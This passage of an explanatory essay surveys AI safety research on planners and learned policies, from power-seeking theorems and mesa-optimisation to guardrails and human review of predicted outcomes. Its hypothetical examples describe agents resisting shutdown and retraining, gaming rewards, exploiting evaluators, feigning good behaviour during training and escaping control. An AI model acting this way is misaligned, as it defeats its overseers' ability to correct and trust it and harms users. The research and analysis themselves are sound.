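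Those errors matter more in an agent than in a system that only answers questions, because an agent that compares many actions may choose one that the guardrail has wrongly approved. Bengio proposes to train the agent and the guardrail as a single network, so that developers can stop the agent from optimising where the guardrail is uncertain. This works if the guardrail is uncertain wherever it makes mistakes, but a confident mistake would give no warning. He told 80,000 Hours that the mathematics behind the predictor's guarantees also covers the agent, but the July 2026 paper proves its theorem only for the predictor and leaves the safety of agents built on it to future work.

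The guarantees would not cover deliberate misuse, such as someone removing the guardrail or telling the agent to fend for itself. Bengio says he now thinks a small group using AI to seize lasting power is probably a greater danger than an accidental loss of control.

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to fine-tune existing open models, which would be quicker but lose the mathematical guarantees. It had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, and a model on the scale of the leading companies' would cost billions, according to Wiblin. He also reports that critics fear Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

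## The view that an explicit planner is the most dangerous kind of agent

Bengio would turn his predictor into an agent by adding a program that searches for high-scoring actions. Some researchers think most of the danger comes from that search. Better predictions and a longer search improve a planner's work, but they also help it find harmful plans that its designers never thought to penalise.

### Why different goals lead to the same plans

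An *instrumental goal* is something an agent seeks because it helps with many different final goals. Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell each argued that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power for this reason. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, in which a machine asked to prove a famous mathematical conjecture turns the whole planet into computing hardware.

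The same thing can happen in a smaller case. Suppose a warehouse robot moves 100 boxes a day and scores its plans by how many boxes it will move in the next seven days. The staff intend to switch it off for repairs on the last two days. Its world model predicts that it will move 500 boxes if it lets them, and 700 if it blocks the door to the room with the switch. The planner therefore blocks the door, although its objective does not include survival.

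The robot would also resist a change to its objective. Suppose the staff plan to reprogram it after three days to handle fragile boxes gently, which would slow it to 60 boxes a day. The planner scores that future with its current objective and gets 540 boxes, so blocking the door still scores higher. Taking batteries from other robots to work through the night would raise the total further.

This requires that the robot can block the door, that its world model correctly predicts the result, and that its objective contains no large enough penalty for blocking it. The robot doesn't need the desire to dominate that LeCun says engineers would have to build in. Whether most goals favour such plans depends on how one counts goals.

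### The power-seeking theorems

Alex Turner, who led the 2019 work at Oregon State University, proposed a way to count them. He and his colleagues model the world as a finite Markov decision process, which has a fixed set of states and actions and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. The agent always knows which state it is in. It also behaves optimally, meaning that it gets as much reward as anyone could. They define the agent's power in a state $s$ as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

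$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, which gives each state a number, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. $V_R^*$ is the most total reward the agent can expect, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

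Suppose the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of about 0.67, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

The main theorem is about agents that maximise long-run average reward. Any reward function can be varied by shuffling its values among the states. If one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many of these variants favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, while staying on leaves many outcomes open, so for most variants the optimal agent avoids shutdown.

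*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting argument with Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, cherry and apple. Death gets the 10 in two of them, so going right is best in the other four. If going right led to 99 outcomes instead of two, it would be best in 99% of the possible assignments.

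#### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents are rarely optimal, so the 2022 paper replaces optimality with a weaker condition. Turner and Tadepalli call a way of making decisions retargetable if, whenever its settings lead to one kind of outcome, a rearrangement of those settings leads to the other kind. If each setting that leads to death has $n$ such rearrangements, all different, the settings that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to death by at least $n$ to 1.

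This condition covers many agents besides planners, including one that picks its outcome at random, since a random choice usually falls in the larger set. Saying that an agent "tends to seek power" in this sense therefore doesn't imply that it pursues anything.

Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game with few rewards. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards can't redirect it to another room. Go-Explore, which explores much better, can probably be redirected to goals all over the level. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms, including planners, will generally be more retargetable.

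Explicit planners are retargetable by design. For example, a user can easily give DINO-WM a new goal picture, which is close to what the theorem assumes. But the theorem also covers learning algorithms, so it can't show that planners are the most dangerous agents.

#### What the theorems leave open

The theorems count reward functions without accounting for how likely designers are to choose each one, and designers don't choose at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that designers may still find it hard to write a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

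Keeping options open can also be harmless. The same theory suggests that an optimal robot would usually avoid breaking a vase, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options. And seeking power is not always optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, includes a small environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the first action is optimal only a third of the time. This is possible because power is an average over goals, and an action can have a high average by doing very well for a few of them.

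In the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli say their results do not prove that people will build misaligned, power-seeking AI. The results give no cause for concern if the agent shares human interests, or if its decisions aren't retargetable. Training uses rewards to adjust a network's behaviour, and Turner also warns that the trained network may have a goal other than its reward function, or no particular goal.

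This last reservation matters for learned policies but much less for an explicit planner, which does use its objective to choose every plan. If anything, the reservation supports the view that explicit planners are the riskier design.

### Fresh search and learned answers

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, makes a more direct comparison in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. *Direct optimisation* works out an answer from scratch in each new situation. *Amortised optimisation* learns from many solved examples how to go straight from a situation to an answer, so the cost of training is spread over many cheap uses. Explicit planners use the first method and learned policies the second. In simplified notation, for a situation $x$ and a plan $a$:

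$$a_{\text{direct}}(x)=\underset{a}{\arg\min}\;C(x,a)$$

$$a_{\text{amortised}}(x)=f_{\phi^*}(x),\qquad \phi^*=\underset{\phi}{\arg\min}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,a^*)\sim D}\big[L(a^*,f_\phi(x))\big]$$

$C$ is the cost of the plan's predicted outcome. $D$ is a dataset of situations paired with good answers $a^*$, $f_\phi$ is a network with weights $\phi$, and $L$ measures how far the network's answer is from the recorded one. The direct optimiser evaluates the cost when it decides, while the cost affects the amortised optimiser only through the examples in $D$.

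Millidge thinks direct optimisation can go further beyond past experience than a network without search can. A chess program that searches can play extremely well given only the rules and enough computing power, while a network without search would have to see millions of games. In the warehouse, a network trained to copy human workers would probably have no examples of blocking the door to avoid being switched off, but a planner could discover that plan without an example.

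The same ability makes the behaviour of a direct optimiser harder to bound. With unlimited computing power, a planner would find the plan that best met its objective, however different it was from anything the agent had done before. A planner that passed every safety test might still find a new kind of plan after engineers doubled its search time. Extra computing power would make an amortised optimiser reproduce the pattern in its data more accurately, which should make it safer if harmful actions were very unlikely in that data. Designers of a learned policy can choose its data as well as its objective, while a planner's designers have to rely on the objective.

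The case for amortised systems is strongest when they imitate a fixed set of good examples. One reader of Millidge's post pointed out that reinforcement learning agents generate their own training data. With enough computing power, they may explore so widely that their data will include harmful solutions, which the network then learns. Another reader doubted that anyone can predict how a network will behave far from its training data.

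Most practical planners mix the two methods, as MuZero does with its learned policy and its search. Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation", a commentary on the post, therefore treats them as ends of a spectrum. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a hybrid that relies mainly on learned answers, because they take much less computation. If so, the risk he describes would be greater in systems that rely more on search.

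### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

Turner also objects to designs in which one part of a system proposes plans and another scores them. Suppose designers want an agent to make diamonds. They build an evaluator that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, and the planner looks for the plan with the highest score. A plan can score high because it would produce many diamonds or because the evaluator overestimates how many it would produce. The planner selects plans only by their scores, so it is also searching for plans that the evaluator overrates.

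Turner compares a child who wants to work hard with one who wants his mother to judge that he works hard. At first they behave similarly. As the second child gets cleverer, he finds other ways to improve her opinion of him, and eventually he can earn her highest approval without working at all.

A better evaluator may not solve the problem. Even if the designers used the judgement of wise people who had thought about each plan for thousands of years, the number of possible plans is enormous, and some might contain an argument or a sequence of events that would mislead those people. The agent could select such a plan just by ranking plans by their scores, without tampering with the evaluator or contacting anyone.

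Statisticians call a milder form of this the optimiser's curse. Suppose many plans are equally good and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best-scoring of 10 plans will on average be overrated by about 1.5 points, and the best-scoring of a million by almost 5. When plans differ in quality, the top-scoring one is usually still good despite this overrating. The danger comes from rare plans that are hugely overrated. A small search will probably miss them, but in a very large one they may get nearly all the top scores.

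The evaluator's place in the system affects how likely it is to be exploited. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) discusses helper systems that train or check a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if it is optimising the helper's output than if that output has little to do with its goal. LeCun's guardrail costs are part of what the planner minimises, so they are more exposed. A separate check after planning, like Bengio's, is safer in this respect. But if the agent keeps proposing new plans until one passes, the check becomes part of the search.

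In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Turner said that very few objectives would lead to an acceptable outcome if an agent fully maximised them over all possible futures. He concluded that designers should stop building agents to maximise objectives in this way. He does not object to planning itself, since a person can think of a few plans and choose the one that seems best without making a high score their goal.

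### Byrnes on agents that learn from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that future agents will become superhuman mainly by learning from their own experience. Steven Byrnes agrees with that forecast, but argues in his reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), that such agents would be ruthless by default. He means agents that plan with a learned world model and use a critic to score their plans.

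Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could compute the reward from things the agent can measure. If a user asked to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. It would adjust the combination when the user was dissatisfied.

Byrnes replies that an agent could raise this reward in ways the user would hate. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to lengthen their sleep, or force them to exercise and stop them from switching the agent off. An agent rewarded for a user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Silver has said an agent that responded to human distress would change course before it did much damage. Byrnes answers that the agent could also raise this part of its reward by forcing people to show fewer signs of distress. Letting the network choose among many measurable signals doesn't help if every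 combination has some such loophole.

A second problem is that the critic can differ from the reward it learned from. For example, people can avoid an addictive drug, even though it would be highly rewarding, because they have learned to value other things. Some people who are already addicted take medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which in Byrnes's terms is editing their own reward. An AI agent might likewise act on learned values that its programmers didn't intend. The reward would correct the critic only after the agent had carried out a plan, which would be too late if the plan was to copy itself out of the laboratory.

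Programmers usually fix such faults by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work for years and to produce impressive, profitable systems. But an agent that plans well enough will treat the programmers' intervention as one more obstacle. It could behave well while they were watching, get out of their control, and only then act differently.

#### Why ruthlessness would be the default

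Byrnes thinks people underestimate this danger because they are used to dealing with other people. An agent that sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queueing is a way to get ice cream, but that doesn't make it want to respect the queue. Most people do want to, which Byrnes attributes to an innate reward for fitting in and caring about others. Nobody yet knows how to write that reward as code.

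Language models get some of this behaviour from imitating human text, so Byrnes finds their apparent kindness somewhat reassuring. This reassurance weakens as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, and he already saw signs of that in 2025. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he expects reward loopholes to become a serious problem again, because programmers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language.

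Byrnes's argument combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that skilful planning makes a flawed objective dangerous, which the examples support well. The second is that nobody will find a good enough objective in time. This is a judgement about future research, and Byrnes thinks a suitable reward function probably exists. Silver and Sutton's reward would also be a learned network, which could use a language model to judge conduct in ordinary words. Byrnes expects that this would change how agents exploit the reward but wouldn't stop them from exploiting it, and he supports this with reasons but no experiment.

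### Limiting the search

All these arguments are about powerful searches, but today's planners search very little. The sampling planners in the robot experiments compare a few hundred plans at a time and look only a short way ahead. A warehouse robot that planned one hour ahead would not foresee a shutdown four days away. Looking much further ahead is hard because, as Millidge also notes, prediction errors accumulate.

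This is a good reason not to fear today's robot planners, but it is less reassuring about the agents companies want to build. Even if an agent makes only short plans, a critic that has learned that low scores follow shutdowns would give a low score to any state in which someone is walking towards the switch. Designers could leave out the critic and use only short-term rewards. Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied a related method called MONA, which trains agents not to pursue long-term strategies that people don't understand. Byrnes accepts that short-term rewards might remove the motive to seize power, but thinks they would also make the agent much less useful.

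Another option is *satisficing*, in which the agent accepts a plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The warehouse robot could stop searching once it found a plan that moved at least 450 boxes, and might never consider blocking the door. But blocking the door also moves more than 450 boxes, so the robot would choose that plan if its search reached it first. Turner objects that if the standard is very high, a large share of the plans that meet it may be dangerous.

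A *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, deals with this by controlling where the plans come from. It starts with a source of ordinary plans, such as a model of what human workers would do. It then chooses at random among the best-scoring fraction $q$ of them. This can make any plan at most $1/q$ times as likely as before, so

$$\Pr(\text{harm})\;\le\;\frac{\Pr_{\text{ordinary}}(\text{harm})}{q}$$

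If one ordinary plan in a million is harmful and the agent chooses from the best 1%, the chance of harm is at most one in 10,000. The bound holds even if the objective is badly wrong. But over 1,000 independent decisions, the risk could reach almost 10%. An agent limited to ordinary plans will also seldom do anything much better than people. Designers also need a safe source of plans, and random sequences of actions would not be safe. This is Turner's main doubt about the method.

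### Objectives that value more than outcomes

Most people care about how they get a result as well as the result itself. They may refuse to lie even when a lie would get them what they want. An agent with the same attitude would have goals for the future but also care about how it reached them. *Foom & Doom 2* and the discussion under it call this impure consequentialism. If such an agent cared enough about honesty and about obeying its owner, it would reject the plan to block the door, even though that plan would move more boxes.

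One objection is that such a mixture may not last. A capable agent that reflects on its own motives could decide that its rules obstruct its long-term goals and get rid of the rules. *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, an online discussion, gives the example of a person who doesn't care about money on Tuesdays. On Wednesday he regrets not picking up free money the day before, and looks for a way to stop himself from passing it up again. On this argument, long-term goals push out goals that apply only in some situations. The argument shows that this pressure exists but not how strong it is. It also doesn't extend to a person who values honesty every day, because he has no similar reason to regret being honest.

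A separate, fixed objective could make such values more stable. If the designers write a penalty for deception into it and the agent can't edit it, reflection will not remove the penalty. A plan to edit the objective would also score badly if the penalty covered all the lies the agent would tell afterwards. But it is difficult to word the penalty broadly enough. If it covered only the agent's own statements, a good planner might pay someone else to lie.

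## The view that danger does not depend on whether planning is explicit

If engineers feared the warehouse robot's planner, they could replace it with a learned policy, trained by trial and error to move boxes. The robot would then have no visible search and no written objective at run time. But planning is a good way to move boxes, so training might produce a network that plans within its weights, towards a goal that nobody can read or edit. Researchers who worry about this think the distinction between explicit planners and learned policies matters less than it seems, and some of their arguments favour the explicit planner.

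### Planning that nobody programmed

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for network weights that score well. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimiser, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". Its objective may differ from the training objective. Programmers choose the training objective, but nobody chooses the mesa-optimiser's, which is whatever happened to produce good scores.

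They expect varied tasks to favour networks that search. Training can prepare a response to each situation in advance, or it can build a search procedure that works out a response when the situation arises. Their simple model of this choice is

$$x^*=\underset{x}{\arg\max}\;\left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right]$$

Here $P$ is the total optimisation that training can do, measured in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. $N$ is the number of situations that need different responses, $x$ is the optimisation the network itself does in each one, and $f(x)$ is the optimisation training must use to build a network that can do this.

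Suppose training has 1,000 bits to divide evenly among situations, and building a search procedure would use 400 of them but contribute 10 bits in every situation. With 10 situations, each gets 100 bits without the search procedure and 70 with it. With 100 situations, each gets 10 bits without it and 16 with it, so the search procedure is worth building. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model involves many questionable simplifications.

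A search procedure can also be simpler than the behaviour it produces. A method for finding a way through any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in a long one. Training that favours simple networks might therefore find the general method even if it used only one maze. A limit on the network's running time would instead favour the list, because searching is slow.

#### Goals that fit the training

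Suppose engineers train an agent to reach doors in mazes, and every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will score equally well. If the agent later enters a building with blue doors and red chairs, it may go skilfully to the chairs. More training in the same mazes would not help, because the score depends only on the agent's behaviour, not on the goal behind it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly argues that many different motivations in advanced AI would produce the behaviour that reinforcement learning rewards.

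Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them goals of their own, so some decide not to have children. They also describe a more worrying case, in which a network with the wrong goal understands that it is in training. It might then behave as the programmers want until training ends, to protect its goal from being changed.

The paper gives reasons to expect learned optimisers but reports no experiment that produced one. In 2019 its authors thought no existing system was a dangerous learned optimiser.

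### World models inside learned policies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently versatile agent has a world model, even if it is a learned policy that appears to have neither a world model nor an objective. They also cite studies that found signs of planning inside some trained networks.

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. In a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A user gives the agent a goal, which may be a sequence of steps or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For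 every goal of depth at most $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The theorem makes no assumptions about the agent's design or training.

The proof recovers the world model by asking the agent to choose between goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and a researcher wants to learn this number from a robot's choices alone. The researcher asks the robot to push the door ten times, closing it whenever it opens, and to get either at most $r$ openings or more than $r$. Before pushing, the robot has to turn left if it is aiming for at most $r$ openings and right if it is aiming for more.

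The better choice is "more than six" when $r$ is 6, with a 65% chance, and "at most seven" when $r$ is 7, with a 62% chance. A perfect agent therefore changes its first turn between $r = 6$ and $r = 7$, from which the researcher can infer that the door opens on roughly 65% to 74% of pushes. With 100 pushes, the same method would narrow the range to about one percentage point.

Real agents make mistakes, so the switch may come slightly too early or too late. Richens and colleagues show that the error in the recovered probability is still limited:

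$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

$P$ is the true probability that an action leads to a certain next state, and $\hat P$ is the estimate. If $P$ is 50% and the agent does at least half as well as possible on goals of depth 101, the error is at most 10 percentage points. At depth 10,001, it is at most one point. For any $\delta$ below 1, the bound on the error approaches zero as the goals get deeper. So if an agent sometimes succeeds at long enough tasks, it must know its environment well, even if it usually fails at tasks a perfect agent could do.

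Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. The average error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the goal depth, as the formula would suggest. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of their environment.

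#### What the theorem leaves out

Richens and colleagues take the result as a reason to build world models explicitly. If a capable agent has to learn one anyway, leaving it out of the design saves engineers less work than they might hope. They also suggest extracting a model from an opaque agent and using it to check the agent's plans. This would help with proposals such as Dalrymple's, which depend on an accurate world model.

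But the recovered model may be inaccurate about rare events, which matter a great deal for safety. Suppose an action causes an accident once in every 1,000 times. For the agent that does half as well as possible at depth 101, the theorem permits an error of about 0.6 percentage points, six times the true probability, so the agent could satisfy the theorem while knowing almost nothing about the accident.

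The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan. An agent could instead look up the right action for every goal and history in a table, which would contain the same information. The result also depends on longer tasks, because Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can perfectly pursue goals that concern only the next step without its choices revealing any of the probabilities.

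Most importantly for alignment, the theorem does not identify an agent's objective. The researcher supplies the goals and uses the agent's choices to work out its world model. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a goal from an agent's behaviour and a known world model. An agent could satisfy the theorem's conditions in the test environment by pursuing every goal it was given there, even if it had learned some other goal for situations outside the tests.

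### Selection and control

A system may pursue a goal effectively without searching. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Selection vs Control* that Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser leaves such systems out. He distinguishes two kinds of optimisation. In selection, a process tries many options, gets a score for each and keeps the best, so a bad attempt does no harm. In control, a system gets only one attempt, and each action it takes in the world affects what it can do next.

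A heat-seeking missile is Demski's main example of control. It may have a simple world model to track its target, but it probably steers by a formula instead of comparing possible paths. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat. It responds to many signals and achieves complicated results, although no part of it contains a description of its goal.

Most powerful systems use both selection and control. A chess program is a controller, since it cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible continuations. An explicit planner works the same way. A learned policy is a controller produced by selection, because training tried many settings of the weights before the policy acted. Even a search algorithm must exercise some control, since each option it tests uses computing time that it can't get back.

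Engineers should not judge a planner by its search alone, because a planner can be excellent at selecting the best plan according to its world model and still control the world badly. This happened with the table-clearing robot, which underestimated how many dishes would break.

Some systems separate the world model from the policy even less clearly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use "world model" for networks that predict future observations and actions together. Engineers could not easily replace the policy in such a network while keeping the network's knowledge.

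Demski's distinction supports the view that removing explicit search is not enough to make an agent safe. A controller without search might still push the world strongly in a bad direction. But Demski thinks it would not do so by explicitly planning to betray its operators, so the two kinds of agent still differ. Millidge's comparison of direct and amortised optimisation also suggests this difference. Demski calls the distinction informal and says he is still somewhat confused about it.

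### Pointing a search at a chosen target

If training does produce a network that searches, engineers might be able to take advantage of it. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, proposes this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Engineers would use interpretability tools, which analyse what a network's internal numbers represent, to do three things:

1. Find the network's internal concept of what people want it to aim for, such as "what the user intends".
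2. Find its general-purpose search procedure.
3. Rewire the search so that it aims for that concept.

This method takes advantage of a separable objective. If the network's goal is an input to its search, engineers can replace the goal and keep the network's skill, rather than hoping that training produced the right goal. They would still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth would not trust the method with a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong goal could be catastrophic. He also expects that engineers would have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, before a system with the wrong goal became too capable.

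The proposal assumes that the network has a suitable concept and a search that can accept any target. Commenters on Wentworth's post mainly dispute the second assumption. One points out that a network can't compare an astronomical number of plans, so most of its skill may lie in deciding which few to consider. Changing how it ranks ten plans would achieve little if all ten came from a process aimed at something else. Another gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which has fast rules for judging whether a position is likely to lead to a win. Those rules would be little use if the goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible.

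Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment and work for many goals. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives a straight-line distance that can guide a search to any destination. He also points out that people regularly apply their general problem-solving skill to new tasks, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. These are good reasons to think a general search is possible, but they don't show that training will produce one. Efficiency may well favour shortcuts tied to the training task.

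An explicit planner avoids much of this difficulty, because engineers already know where its search is and where the objective enters, as with DINO-WM's goal picture. It is harder to describe a target such as "what the user intends" in the terms the system has learned. *The pointer resolution problem*, a critique of Wentworth's proposal, warns that even if a network has concepts corresponding to what people care about, they could be very fuzzy.

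### Are visible goals safer?

An explicit planner may seem safer because people can read its objective, and Hubinger and colleagues give some support to this view. If engineers build a strong search procedure into an agent, a hidden one learned in training would improve its performance less. Engineers can also train a network directly to predict the reward and let the built-in search use its predictions. Training then penalises a wrong prediction even when it happens to lead to good behaviour. A learned policy gets no such correction, because training scores only its behaviour.

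However, a network that predicts reward is also learned. If its training data included only red doors, it may give a high score to anything red, and a planner would then search efficiently for red things. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that training such a network directly does not determine how it will score unfamiliar situations.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows this happening to a critic. The experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs to the right to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and kept running right. Its critic gave the highest value to states where the agent was touching the wall, but the policy kept going past the wall whenever it could.

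The CoinRun agent did not plan, but a planner that used this critic to score the end of each plan would probably steer towards the wall. Engineers who read the fixed terms in its cost would find nothing about walls. The objective in LeCun's architecture also includes a critic, so engineers can read only part of it. A readable objective helps most when designers have written most of it themselves.

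More speculatively, a world model could also contain goals. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people may require something like human judgement, including motives for choosing one option over another. A network that learned to represent such motives might reuse the same machinery to pursue its own goals. If a planner's world model did this, it could influence the agent through false predictions, such as forecasting an accident whenever a plan would let the staff retrain it.

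Engineers can check a world model's predictions against what happens, a test they can't apply to a goal implicit in a learned policy. But they can make this comparison only for plans the agent carries out. If a false forecast leads the planner to reject a plan every time, engineers may never get to test the forecast. The same concern applies when Bengio's Predictor blocks an action.

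## Can people judge a plan by its predicted consequences?

The robot that swept the dishes into a bin had correctly predicted that six of them would break. Its objective gave the dishes no weight, but its owner would have cared if they broke. If the robot had shown her the prediction before it moved, she could have refused the plan without anyone first writing a better cost function. A learned policy doesn't produce such a prediction, so a person checking its next action has to predict the outcome themselves.

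*From Control to Foresight* (2026) proposes that agents built on language models present several simulated futures, with the risks, trade-offs and uncertainties of each, for a person to compare before the agent commits to one. Yang (2026) similarly argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that agents should do most of their learning inside a world model when mistakes are costly, as they are for an agent with access to someone's money.

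Showing a person the prediction helps only if it is accurate, they can understand it, it includes whatever would make them object, and they have time to judge it. Any of these conditions can fail when a robot clears a dinner table. An inaccurate forecast of 0.4 broken dishes would mislead the owner as well as the planner. She would not understand a latent state of 328,000 numbers. A predicted video from above might not show a crack underneath a plate. And judging every movement of the robot's arm would take her longer than clearing the table herself.

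### Teaching an objective with imagined events

The most direct experiments use a method called ReQueST, in which people judge imagined events before the agent starts work. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, describe the procedure:

1. An agent explores at random, and a world model learns from the recordings.
2. A program uses the world model to compose imagined sequences of events.
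3. The user labels each step of a sequence as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. A group of neural networks learns to predict the labels, and their average prediction determines the reward. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the user is satisfied.
5. A planner acts in the real environment, using the world model and the learned reward.

The program composes four kinds of sequence. It looks for events on which the networks disagree, events unlike any the user has labelled, and events with a very low predicted reward, which are often unsafe. It also looks for events with a very high predicted reward, so that if the networks have wrongly learned to reward something bad, the user can correct the label before a planner pursues it.

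In simplified form, the program looks for the sequence

$$\tau^*=\underset{\tau}{\arg\max}\;\big[J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)\big]$$

where $J$ measures how useful a label would be, $p$ is how probable the world model considers the sequence, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to realism. A low $\lambda$ lets the program ask about rare dangers, but the sequences may be too strange for the user to understand. In a car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues got the best results when every sequence had to be possible according to the world model. In a navigation task they needed a low $\lambda$, because the danger was in a place the agent hardly ever reached during training.

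In that task, the agent started in the corner opposite a trap, but in the final test it started near the trap and had to go round it. Agents that had learned only from labels on real events failed 75% of the time. The ReQueST agent recognised every unsafe state and never entered the trap, even during training. However, a program with access to the correct answers supplied all the labels, so the experiment showed that good labels on imagined events can teach a safe objective, but did not test whether people can provide them.

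Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested this with people. Their agent moved around a 3D arena and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring while trying to avoid danger, and a world model learned from the recordings to predict future camera images. One contractor then spent ten hours judging 700 clips generated by the model, drawing a curve for each that rose as the agent approached an apple and went below zero near the edge.

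The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard reinforcement learning agent. The standard agent ate all three but fell more than 900 times while learning, even in its best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by the contractors who explored the arena. In other arenas the danger was touching blocks that carried the agent's reward signal, and only ReQueST learned the task there.

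Nobody reviewed the agent's plans once it was running, because a person could not have kept up. An episode lasted about 15 seconds and could involve 18 rounds of planning, each comparing 128 imagined futures of 100 steps. The contractor needed about 90 seconds to judge 50 steps. At that rate, judging only the chosen plans would take 54 minutes per episode, and judging all the candidates would take about 115 hours. Giving a yes or no would be quicker than drawing a curve, but still far too slow.

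ReQueST avoids the delay by learning a reward from people's judgements, but a planner can exploit errors in that reward, as in any learned objective. People catch some of these errors in advance when shown the highest-scoring clips, but a few hundred clips cannot cover everything a longer search might find.

Rahtz and colleagues wanted to check the finished agent by running it inside the world model, but the predictions didn't stay coherent for a whole episode or match the real arena closely enough. The clips used to learn the reward each covered less than a second of play. The method also relies on people recognising danger, preferably while it can still be avoided. If a robot drops a porcelain cup over a stone floor, there is almost no warning before the cup breaks. These are early results on small tasks, and Rahtz and colleagues leave real robots to future work.

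### Checking what a computer agent is about to do

Newer systems apply a similar idea to agents that operate computers and phones. Before the agent acts, a language model serves as the world model and predicts the consequences in words.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to predict how each action proposed by a computer-use agent would change the screen immediately and how it would likely affect the rest of the task. The same model then checks both predictions against a list of safety rules. If the risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and has to propose something else. In one case, an agent setting up a software project proposed changing the computer's main installation of the Python programming language. This would have got the project running but broken other programs that depended on the old version. A check of only the current screen would probably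 have allowed it. Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks.

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for phones, where one wrong tap can send money or delete data. It trains a model to describe the next screen, label the action safe or unsafe, and give a reason. With one agent, SeerGuard raised a combined score for safety and usefulness from 0.191 to 0.596.

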